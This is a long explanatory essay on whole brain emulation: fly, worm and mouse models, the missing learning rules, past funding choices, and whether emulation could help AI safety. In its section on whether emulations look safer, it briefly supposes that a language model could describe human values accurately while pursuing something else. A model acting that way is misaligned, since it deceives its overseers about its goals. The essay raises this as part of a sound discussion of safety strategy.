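| Walking | A signal for forward speed | Coordination of six legs and all their joints |
| Turning | Signals from two types of steering neuron | How sharply to turn for a given signal, and the steps themselves |
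| Grooming | A path from touch neurons to a grooming command | The virtual dust that sets off the touch neurons, and the leg movements |
| Feeding | A path from sugar neurons to MN9 | The feeding movement |
| Visual activity in the brain display | Predicted responses of visual neurons | (Almost no effect on what the fly does) |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord turn their commands into movement. Eon's model has no nerve cord, which is a large omission because much of the control of behaviour may happen there. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* covers a map of the fly's whole nervous system that challenges the idea that behaviour has a central controller.

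*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a short script could replace the connectome in Eon's demonstration and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who advises Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, wants tests of the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

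In *The digital sphinx* (2026), University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues responded by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring could not have contained instructions for using them. The trained network had learned to make the body walk, using the worm's nervous system as a source of varied signals.

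It is unclear how closely this matches what Eon did. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it set the links between brain and body by hand. Reviewers of the sphinx paper agreed that Eon's claim lacked rigour, but they wanted Brunton's team to test whether the model still walked with a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's wiring. One reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm, since crawling, like walking, is rhythmic.

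Eon could run the same control. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in the original brain model, its response to sugar almost disappeared. Eon has not published an equivalent test of the fly in the video, and it had not released the code connecting brain and body when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* appeared. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it an "embodied model" instead. The demonstration is useful engineering, but it adds very little to the 2024 paper's evidence that a connectome can produce behaviour.

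### Forty years with the worm's map

With only 302 neurons, the worm ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, and an ordinary computer can run a detailed model of it.

OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began around 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. The simulated worm could crawl in a basic way, but for years signals went only from its neurons to its body, so it could not sense the results of its actions.

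BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in December 2024, closed that loop. Its neurons have realistic shapes and 14 types of ion channel, and they drive 96 muscles in a soft body that moves through simulated fluid. As it moves, the worm senses changes in food concentration and zigzags towards the source. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* says the model covers all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136. The researchers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and estimated the rest from their functional groups. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin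 of the worm. It cannot do most of what a worm does, such as sleep, mate or learn to avoid harmful smells.

The worm emulation remains unfinished mainly because researchers have too few measurements. The 1986 connectome combined parts of five animals, and later maps suggest that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. To measure a neuron's electrical properties directly, a researcher has to cut open an immobilised worm and record from one cell, or at most a few. Researchers can image far more cells at once with a microscope, but only about half the nervous system, and too slowly to capture fast signals. A moving worm also bends, which makes its neurons hard to track.

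Researchers could train a network to predict the worm's neural activity from past recordings, without modeling the biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an attempt that used data from 284 worms and made useful predictions about 20 steps ahead, with each step lasting roughly 0.7 seconds. They calculate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

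The work has also lacked an organisation to do it. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called in 2021 for an institute that would bring the necessary specialists together. In 2023 another group proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to learn how each one turns inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The worm's history shows that a connectome is far from enough, but it doesn't show that an emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet collected the data for a proper attempt.

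### Predicting a mouse and simulating one

The best model of the mouse recordings in the MICrONS project does not use the wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). They then kept the central part of the network fixed and adapted the rest to new mice. For the MICrONS mouse, they used about 42 minutes of data from each recording session.

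A score of 1 means the predictions are as accurate as the randomness of real neurons allows. For the MICrONS mouse, typical scores were 0.58 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for networks trained on that mouse alone. In other mice, the model could also predict responses to moving dots and other patterns unlike anything in its training. This lets researchers simulate new experiments on tissue they have already cut up. But the model's internal layers do not correspond to the mouse's neurons, and it needs the animal's real running speed and pupil size as inputs. By the Oxford roadmap's definitions, it is a good simulation of part of a brain but not an emulation.

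The opposite approach is to build all the biological machinery first and work on accuracy later. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had about nine million neurons, each divided into several compartments, and 26 billion synapses. It took roughly half a minute to compute one second of brain activity. The team had no synapse-level map of the whole cortex, so it generated the wiring from databases of cell types and coarser maps of the connections between regions. The result is statistically similar to a mouse cortex but doesn't reproduce the cortex of any particular mouse.

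The Fugaku simulation mainly shows that a lack of computing power is not what prevents a mouse emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that if neurons are modeled more simply, a single modern chip could do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, although the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds. More chips would provide enough memory, but the measurements needed for an emulation would still be missing.

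### A brain that cannot learn

In the fly model, every connection keeps the strength it had when the simulation began. The network can still hold information briefly in its ongoing activity, much as a real fly keeps track of which way it is facing, but the information is lost once that activity fades. If the model fly tasted something bitter after a particular smell a thousand times, it would still respond to the smell as it did the first time.

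Real flies learn such associations quickly. When a smell and a punishment coincide, dopamine weakens certain synapses from the neurons that respond to the smell. A very simple version of the rule is

Δw = −η × s × d

where Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, s is the activity of the smell neuron, d is the amount of dopamine and η sets the speed of learning. A modeller would need rules like this for each kind of synapse that learns, with the right speeds and limits, and further rules for how memories fade or become permanent. Over longer periods neurons also grow new synapses and remove old ones, so even the wiring diagram becomes out of date. A connectome records one moment in this process. It may preserve the results of past learning, but it doesn't show how to continue.

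This gap is very serious for the early hopes about safety. Salamon's emulated researchers and Armstrong's emulated adviser were both meant to think for a thousand subjective years or more. An emulation that could not form new memories would be of little use for either purpose. A slightly wrong learning rule might be worse, because its errors could build up. If a fault made the average synapse 0.1% stronger each day and nothing corrected it, synapses would be 44% stronger after a year. Living brains correct such drift, but a modeller would have to copy those corrections accurately too. Tests on the first day could miss errors that would gradually turn the emulation into a different person.

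### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

The 2024 fly model is the best evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom's hope that complete data and local rules would be enough. It had the wiring, a guess about whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory, and one adjustable number. It had no built-in description of how feeding works, yet it reproduced much of the feeding circuit.

Byrnes argued in a 2023 essay that this approach will not produce a human upload. Neurons contain complicated machinery, and only some of it affects what a circuit computes. Someone who understands the circuit can tell which details to keep. If a group of cells acts as a clock, for instance, a modeller can replace it with any clock that keeps the same time and responds to the same signals. Without that understanding, the modeller has to measure and reproduce everything that might matter. Some errors are certain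 to remain, and nobody will know where to look for them when the emulation fails.

The fly work partly supports this. Shiu and colleagues could explain what went wrong with Phantom and Usnea because biologists had worked out much of the feeding circuit and knew what its neurons should do. Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that their circuit detects motion before they could train their model. Nobody knows what most circuits in the human cortex compute, so a modeller there would have neither kind of help.

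Zanichelli and colleagues propose a possible way around the problem, which is to collect complete data on wiring, molecules and activity from worms, fish and flies, and use the data to learn how structure determines function. Software could then infer how a mammal's neurons behave from a scan that shows enough of their molecules. If this worked, large amounts of data would replace much of the understanding that Byrnes thinks necessary. But no one has done it even for the worm, and rules learned from flies may not apply to the kinds of learning that matter most in people.

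Byrnes's argument is stronger for now, at least for emulating a particular person. Local rules can reproduce a reflex, but an emulation of a person would have to keep learning for years without losing that person's character, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that without knowing a lot about how the brain learns. Researchers may therefore have to discover how the cortex learns before they can copy anyone. This makes the Singularity Institute's second premise, that brain research would yield neuromorphic AI before an emulation, more plausible than deep learning's history alone suggests.

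## Could an early push have brought emulation before advanced AI?

An early push would almost certainly not have produced a human brain emulation before advanced AI. In 2010 the people worried about AI had very little money, and governments that later spent billions on brain research did not come close to an emulation. A sustained effort might still have produced something smaller, such as an accurate software emulation of a worm or a full set of images of a mouse brain. The Singularity Institute's group assumed that any push within its reach would be too weak, or would leak too much, to put emulation first, and it was right that such a push would have been too weak.

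### What the community could have spent

The Singularity Institute's income in 2011 was $946,356, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $4.2 billion on neuroscience in 2008, more than four thousand times as much, according to *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025).

The institute's income from 2010 to 2020 was $34.6 million, 70% of which arrived after 2016, when deep learning was already well ahead. If the institute had spent all of it on emulation, and each researcher cost $150,000 a year with equipment, it could have paid for about 21 researchers on average over the eleven years. That is a noticeable number in so small a field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even now fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, or perhaps 5,000 counting neighbouring areas.

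*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates current spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The institute's entire income for those eleven years would therefore have funded work at today's level for one to three years. The field was presumably smaller in 2010, so the money would have made a bigger difference then, but researchers had much worse tools.

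Lobbying for public grants might have brought more money to brain simulation than the Singularity Institute had to spend. In 2011 six teams were competing for at least two very large European research grants, and one of them proposed to simulate the human brain. *Team may be chosen to receive $1.4 billion to simulate human brain* calculated that a 1% chance of swaying the committee was worth $14 million in expected funds, about fifteen times the Singularity Institute's income that year. It suggested hiring a PR agency or professional lobbyists, or getting European forum members to contact the grant programme, which had very few followers on social media.

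The post did not say whether readers should try to help or hinder emulation. Its author noted that the forum had no agreed view on the subject and asked people not to take a public position yet. One commenter replied that anyone who thought emulation research endangered humanity should want the weakest plausible team to win, unless they objected to that kind of dishonesty. Another reader noted that some of the teams were not working on brains at all, so opponents could back one of those.

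There was a decent safety case for opposing the brain team. Its website described no plan to scan an individual, and it promised benefits such as brain-like computing and "brain-enabled robots". The project therefore offered neuromorphic AI without a trusted person's values, which was the wrong combination by the Singularity Institute's own reasoning. But the discussion ended inconclusively and the brain team won anyway, so any effort spent campaigning for it would have been unnecessary.

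### A worm for a million dollars

One small push began around 2011, when David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, started Nemaload, a project to emulate the worm *C. elegans*. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes the plan, which was to activate neurons in living worms with light, many thousands of times, and record how the rest of the nervous system responded. Dalrymple gave himself a 76% chance of a complete working simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by 2020.

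Dalrymple left the project in 2012. He had raised about $10,000 from Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and $100,000 from Peter Thiel, a main donor to the Singularity Institute. The full budget was about $1 million, which the institute's 2011 income would almost have covered. According to the forum retrospective *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, Dalrymple later said that $1 million in seed money would have kept him from cancelling when he did.

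The money would probably not have been enough for Dalrymple to meet his first deadline. In 2012, precise electrical recordings covered only about three cells at a time. The brighter calcium sensors that made it practical to watch many neurons at once and two much faster kinds of microscope appeared between 2013 and 2015. Dalrymple has said he was overconfident about how easy the project would be.

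He was more surprised that nobody continued the work. By his account, there was very little work towards a worm emulation from 2014 to 2017, and the month a student spent in one MIT laboratory one summer may have been several per cent of the world's total effort. He blames academic career incentives, because the project needed advances in about six specialities at once, a partial emulation was hardly worth publishing, and worms are a poor model for human brain disease.

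None of those obstacles would have stopped a private donor who wanted the answer. A steady million dollars a year could have kept a team together until the new sensors and microscopes arrived. Neuron-by-neuron experiments like those Randi and colleagues published in 2023 might also have happened several years earlier. The community's own money could have done the most here, though an emulated worm in 2020 would still have left human emulation decades away.

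### Two large brain programmes

The winning European team became the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. It was supposed to get €1 billion but received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The €607 million was still nearly twenty times the Singularity Institute's income from 2010 to 2020. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the project, said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

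The Human Brain Project never came close to emulating a human brain. In 2014 Markram and two fellow executives cut a large part of its research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. A committee of outside experts then told the project to define its goals more clearly, and in 2015 its board disbanded the three-person executive.

In the years that followed, the project's researchers mostly built things that other neuroscientists could use. They mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, modelled part of the hippocampus with some 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, and set up a shared computing platform. They also made "digital twins" of people with epilepsy by combining each patient's brain scans with a mathematical model. They recruited 356 people for a trial of whether the twins help surgeons locate the source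 of seizures. Each twin represents an individual, but hospital scans are far too coarse to show synapses, let alone memories.

The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications and 155 participating institutions. EBRAINS, which runs the project's computing platform, says in its *Independent expert report* that an independent panel judged the ten years strongly positively. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was less impressed: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The two judgements are compatible, because a programme can produce plenty of good neuroscience without getting much closer to a whole brain.

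The US BRAIN Initiative also began in 2013 and has been much better funded. Its budget was $620 million in 2022 and $680 million in 2023, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, so in two years it received about twice what the Human Brain Project got in ten. Its budget more than halved over the next two years, and the spending bill described in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* would raise it to $429 million for 2026. One of its two funding sources ends after that year, so 150 organisations have asked for $468 million for 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

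The initiative aims to develop tools for cataloguing, monitoring and measuring the brain. It helped pay for the female fruit fly's connectome and for an atlas of more than 5,000 cell types in the mouse brain. Both would help anyone building an emulation, but after more than a decade and several billion dollars there is no complete connectome of any mammal.

Neither programme was a fair test of whether money helps, because neither set out to copy an individual or spent its early years trying to scan a whole mammal brain. Markram's group began with the simulation and planned to fill in the biology as it went. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* gives an early criticism by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, who credited the group with realistic model neurons but objected that it had no connectome of the cortex to show how to connect them. A programme that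 started with scanning would have avoided that mistake.

An early push would have had more trouble avoiding the politics of large research programmes. These programmes need the cooperation of hundreds of scientists who have their own questions to answer, and who may revolt if a few leaders narrow the goal, as happened with the Human Brain Project in 2014. If safety-minded promoters had won government money for emulation, much of it would probably have gone to ordinary neuroscience. A premature push might even have set emulation back, because a prominent failure can make later work harder. Asterisk's article describes a stigma that the Human Brain Project left on brain simulation.

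### When forecasters expected an emulation

Sandberg's 2014 model separates the factors that money might have sped up. For each simulated history, he drew a level of biological detail at random, usually close to the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and worked out how much computing power an emulation would need at that level. He also drew a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future path for the price of computing. From these he calculated the year when a project could afford its computer.

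Serious research on scanning started at a random date in the following 30 years. Success in scanning typically took about another ten. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model started at the same time, but Sandberg gave it a much wider range because he thought it the hardest part to predict. An emulation had to wait for the slowest of the three:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

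Speeding up one of the three technologies would bring emulation sooner only if that technology would otherwise arrive last. In Sandberg's model, hardware came last in 56% of histories, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, so paying for faster microscopes would have changed the date in fewer than one history in ten. This somewhat understates the value of microscopes, since better scans would also help neuroscience. Sandberg says that a better model might include this effect.

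The median arrival date was 2064, excluding the fifth of histories in which computing stopped improving before an emulation became affordable. When Sandberg used an older dataset on computing prices, an early arrival became more likely, but hardware remained inadequate in 51% of histories. He recommends taking the results "with a great deal of salt". In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), other researchers examine whether emulation is plausible by 2063 and add a simulated body and environment to the list of things to build.

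Schons, writing twelve years later with far more data, is more optimistic. If an emulation of a brain with under a million neurons succeeds first, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are very uncertain, since costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because its makers will have to combine data from many brains.

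| Forecast | Central date | Range | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, main version | 2064 | Half of arrivals between 2053 and 2080, 2.4% before 2040 | Human brain emulation |
| Sandberg, older computing data | 2059 | Half of arrivals between 2047 and 2074, 10% before 2040 | Human brain emulation |
| Schons | Late 2040s | Up to 50 years later | Generic human brain emulation |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | 2031 to 2036 | By 2046 | AGI |

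The last row gives one writer's expectation in 2026, and several leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner. Even with the writer's dates, one to three years of extra progress from an early push would have been far too little. The push would have had to bring Schons's forecast forward by more than a decade and Sandberg's by about thirty years. It would also have had to produce a copy of a particular person, which Schons's forecast does not include.

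Hardware has turned out better than Sandberg feared, largely because of deep learning. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which companies also use to train AI. AI companies now buy these chips by the million. Nobody did in 2010, so a project that reached its other goals early would still have had to wait for the hardware. As late as 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China needed 14,000 of these processors to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120 of natural speed. They had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers.

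So deep learning had an advantage over emulation that few people noticed in 2010. The same computers that would have made emulation practical also made deep learning work, and deep learning could use them immediately.

### What money could have bought in 2010

Microscopes were the easiest thing to buy. Electron microscopes were already good enough, and at least one laboratory had machines for slicing tissue and collecting the slices. In the 2010s a government could have paid $200 million to $300 million for something like Wellcome's later plan to image a mouse brain. That was six to nine times the Singularity Institute's income for the whole decade.

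Better tissue preparation might also have come sooner. Researchers first reported expansion microscopy in 2015, but chemists had known about gels that swell in water for decades. If more people had been looking for cheap ways to see synapses, someone might have thought of using these gels earlier. Researchers then needed years of chemistry to get from the first modest expansions to the 16-fold or greater expansion that tracing requires, and more laboratories could have shortened that work.

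Tracing, however, includes proofreading, which would cost about $70 billion for a whole mouse brain at the cost per neuron that Schons gives for rodents. Google's PATHFINDER greatly reduces that work, but it came out only in 2025. No amount of funding could have produced it in 2010, because it depends on deep learning, modern chips and years of earlier tracing.

Money could have paid for early versions of neuron-tracing software, but the methods would also have spread to AI research, a risk the Singularity Institute's group doesn't seem to have considered. Seung and his colleagues were using convolutional networks to trace neurons by 2007. In 2012, some months before the famous ImageNet result, a Swiss team led by Dan Cireșan used a deep convolutional network to win a contest to find the edges of neurons in electron microscope images. Three years later, Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues in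 Germany tested a new design, U-Net, on images from the same contest, and engineers later used it in popular image generators.

The neural networks used to trace neurons did not lead to today's language models. But the group worried that brain mapping would reveal how the cortex works, when the more immediate risk was that people trying to map brains would get better at deep learning. A well-funded programme for tracing neurons in 2010 would also have trained deep-learning engineers, so if it affected the race between emulation and AI at all, it could easily have helped AI.

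Recording living brains is the bottleneck that money has eased least. According to Schons, researchers can now collect about a thousand times as much data per second from living neurons as they could in the 1980s. Recording every neuron in a mouse would take roughly another 700-fold increase, and recording a human brain would take over a thousand times more than that. Current methods also get light less than a millimetre into living tissue, so adding microscopes would not be enough to record a larger brain.

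### Would it have been worth having the option?

People who regret the decision can argue, without claiming that emulation would have arrived before advanced AI, that a programme begun in 2010 and sustained regardless of fashion might have had mouse connectomes ready by now. If AI had then stalled, or governments had agreed to halt it, another route to powerful minds would already have been under way. In 2010 it was reasonable to expect a long wait for AGI, so this option would have looked more valuable then than it does now.

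A programme with the Human Brain Project's money, focused solely on scanning, could plausibly have started imaging a mouse brain by about 2015 and finished in the early 2020s. It could have stored the images until tracing software improved, and people might be tracing them now. A finished mouse connectome by 2026 is less likely because the best tracing tools are so new, and a human connectome by then would have been impossible.

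The stored images might also have been inadequate, because electron microscopes miss molecular details that an emulation may need. In that case, somebody would have to prepare and scan another brain. Even with a complete map, researchers would know about as much as they do today about the main scientific problem, how mapped neurons behave and learn. Schons's dates put the first human emulation roughly ten years or more after the first mouse emulation, so an early mouse connectome would have been the start of a long project.

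The option is worth having only if AI develops slowly. Koene (2024) considers that case in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starting from the argument that AI companies are rapidly using up what they can gain by spending more. If computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion don't produce AGI, he reasons, further progress may depend on ideas from the human brain, so anyone who wants to hedge should work on emulation now. He expected it to be clear within a few years whether such clusters would produce AGI. More than two years later, AI is still improving quickly.

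Koene's hedge is also mainly against failing to build AGI. He values emulation partly because it would show how different parts of the brain combine their methods, which engineers could use without emulating anyone. The Singularity Institute's group would have seen this as a reason not to pursue emulation. If AI had stalled in 2020, a well-funded brain-mapping programme might have restarted AI progress before producing a single emulated person.

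The cheaper option was to test early whether emulation works. For a few million dollars, a small team could have spent the 2010s trying to make a simulated worm learn and behave like a particular living one. Success would have given later donors a tested method, and a well-documented failure would have shown them which measurements were missing. The community could have afforded this experiment, which nobody has finished in the fifteen years since.

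## Does emulation itself merit safety money today?

In 2011 the main argument against promoting emulation was that it might bring superintelligence sooner. By 2023 superintelligence seemed to be coming soon anyway, and some people who were worried about AI began to ask whether an emulated human could still arrive in time to help. They have held workshops and given small grants. Two long assessments from 2026 advise against doing much more. One finds that emulations would come too late and cost too much, and the other that the research itself would be dangerous.

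### How the question came back

Eth's 2017 paper had left room for the idea by allowing that some emulation projects might not help neuromorphic AI. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised a workshop that Carboncopies held in March 2019 on whether emulation would reduce or increase the risk from AI. Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, suggested that emulation might let people keep pace with AI, or might instead let one emulated villain dominate everyone. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study threats to humanity, doubted that people could keep pace this way, since nobody could have done much to help horses compete with cars. He also wondered whether an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Ben Goertzel, who organises a series of AGI conferences, thought emulation a terrible way to build a self-improving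 AI.

Sandberg and Koene were less worried about leaks than the Singularity Institute's group had been. They thought an emulation project could focus on reproducing low-level processes in neurons and might not reveal much about the brain's algorithms.

The discussion became more urgent in May 2023, when the Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for two days. The organisers, who included Sandberg, observed that earlier debates had assumed emulation was a long way off and the timing of AGI was very uncertain. Many people now expected AGI sooner. If a concerted effort could bring emulation forward, software with human values might exist in time to reduce the danger from software without them. The organisers said this would require that AGI not be extremely close, that the effort be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and that it not create other serious risks.

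Speakers disagreed about how much time was left. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human within five years, and thought scanning every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million. Dalrymple, who had abandoned his worm project a decade earlier, presented a plan for a world with ten years left before AGI. It combined expansion microscopy, fluorescent stains for the receptors at synapses, and experiments on slices of human brain and lab-grown tissue. AI would fill in whatever the scan missed. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

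That November Sandberg and Thiergart took part in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about Dalrymple's plan. The dialogue's organiser considered the plan "huge if true" and had found that few people knew of it. A second Foresight workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, drew more than sixty people, including staff from OpenAI and from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. In the foreword to the workshop's report, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), Foresight's chief executive, Allison Duettmann, presents the work as differential technological development.

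Very little money has followed. Participants in the 2023 workshop voted for the most promising projects, and the three winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Foresight has since supported a few more projects through its grants for AI safety.

### What people would do with an emulation

The oldest proposal is to copy trusted researchers and have the copies work on safety, as Salamon suggested in 2011. Participants at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop added a newer version, in which emulations would supervise AI systems too numerous for living people to watch and supply the human feedback that developers use in training.

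A more ambitious plan is to start with a faithful copy of one person and gradually make it more intelligent, in the hope that the resulting superintelligence keeps that person's values. Other supporters would only study an emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to design other AIs.

These uses require different degrees of fidelity. An emulation that judges one short answer at a time might manage without long-term memory, but one that does research would need it. Turning an emulation into a superintelligence is the most demanding use, because whatever makes the person decent has to survive changes that nobody has ever made to a mind.

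Some of the workshop participants hoped to avoid most of the neuroscience through "lo-fi" emulation, which means trying to imitate an individual from recordings without first measuring and modelling every cell. In 2023 one group proposed to film a mouse and record its sounds throughout its life, then train an artificial neural network to behave as the mouse had. Existing knowledge of brain wiring would constrain the network's structure. Afterwards the group would scan the mouse's connectome to check the result, and test whether the model of a two-year-old mouse reacted to new tasks as the real animal did. They estimated the cost at about $10 million. By the following year, according to Rao, Foresight had a prize programme for a lo-fi mouse brain and had given a grant to Catalin Mitelut of New York University to develop a "Turing test" for cloned animals.

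A lo-fi copy is a simulation by the Oxford roadmap's definitions. It could match everything the mouse did on film and still be wrong about what the mouse would have done elsewhere. The mouse experiment would be scientifically interesting either way, but using a lo-fi copy for AI safety gives up the main reason for preferring emulation. People expected an emulation to have a person's values because it would contain the machinery that produces them. A lo-fi copy is a network trained to imitate behaviour, which AI companies already have. Its one advantage over a scan is that the original can still be alive for comparison.

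### Do emulations still look safer?

In 2011, the alternative to emulation was a hypothetical AI whose designers might get its goals fatally wrong. Today the alternative is a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and that its developers can examine and test as often as they like.

A writer who uses the name djbinder thinks this removes much of emulation's advantage, and makes the case in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a long memo posted on 28 April 2026. djbinder argues that developers can see more of what goes on inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing it. Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from what people write, and researchers can learn more by interviewing living people, without killing anyone to scan their brain.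 Humans are not always trustworthy either, and even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay good as software with unusual powers.

The argument about visibility is weaker than it looks. Engineers could read the state of every simulated neuron in an emulation, just as they can read every number in a language model, but in both cases the hard part is understanding what they read. Language models have the advantage mainly because researchers have studied them for years and have no emulation to study yet.

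A language model can also describe human values accurately and still pursue something else. This is why even a strong opponent of emulation research concedes that the finished product would be worth having. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay apparently by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who came to the Berkeley workshop from MIRI, describes a true human emulation as an aligned or mostly aligned AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would carry large risks, but that these would probably be worth taking given the danger from other AI. One reader of the essay objected that humans are not aligned with one another and that societies with great inequality have rarely treated their weaker members well, so a few vastly enhanced emulations would endanger everybody else.

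A faithful copy of a well-chosen person would probably still have safer goals than an equally capable language model. But that option isn't available yet, and the first emulations are likely to have faults in whatever is hardest to measure. Djbinder uses medical evidence to guess what those faults would be like. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so the brain's moment-to-moment signalling seems to tolerate considerable damage. Learning and mood are more delicate. Some antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think.

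An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone on a long course of drugs, recognisably the same person but with altered judgement and personality. Its makers might not notice, because it could still talk sensibly even if it had become a little more reckless.

Schons had a change of mind for a different reason. Schons began studying emulation mainly to limit the harm from advanced AI, thinking that models given human patterns of thought and behaviour might share human values. By early 2026 Schons was "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development". That remark doesn't suggest that emulations had turned out to be unsafe. Schons still wants people to build them, for instance to test treatments for mental illness in software and to study how the firing of neurons relates to consciousness. Schons also lists as a benefit that engineers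 could find nature's computational solutions and use them elsewhere, which is almost exactly what the Singularity Institute's group feared.

### Late, slow and expensive

Djbinder does not expect a human emulation before AGI. Even a superintelligent AI would need months to produce one, because laboratory work takes time. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before they can be used in experiments. Djbinder allows three to twelve months for working out the functional model, two to four for validating it on a mouse, and another two to four for preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain. Most of these steps have to happen in order. The work might take six months if almost everything succeeded the first time and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment, but it could easily take more than a year. By then, the AI that had helped to build the emulation would probably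 be far more capable than the emulation itself.

The memo also contains a detailed estimate of the hardware. It assumes moderately realistic neurons, each divided into five compartments, and a brain with 170 trillion synapses. Simulating this in real time would require 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of the relevant kind, so simple division gives

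1.4 × 10¹⁹ / 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 200,000 chips

Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second spends nearly all its time on synapses that have received no new signal. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives might make the simulation 10 to 50 times faster.

Memory then becomes the limit, since the chips have to hold 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data. Djbinder concludes that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. This looks a little optimistic, because an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the data would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. Fitting an emulation onto 10,000 would mean compressing the data about four- to sixfold.

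At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An hour of the emulation's work would cost between $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model at once. At the 2023 workshop, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell said that emulation must cost no more than AGI to make economic sense, and on these figures it would cost far more.

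The limit on speed weakens the early hopes even more. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. Running at ten times human speed would allow at most 10 microseconds per step, but the calculations alone take about 11. Djbinder therefore thinks the first emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's project with a four-year lead would gain 20 subjective years instead of four thousand, and Armstrong's emulated adviser would need two centuries to complete its planned thousand years of reflection.

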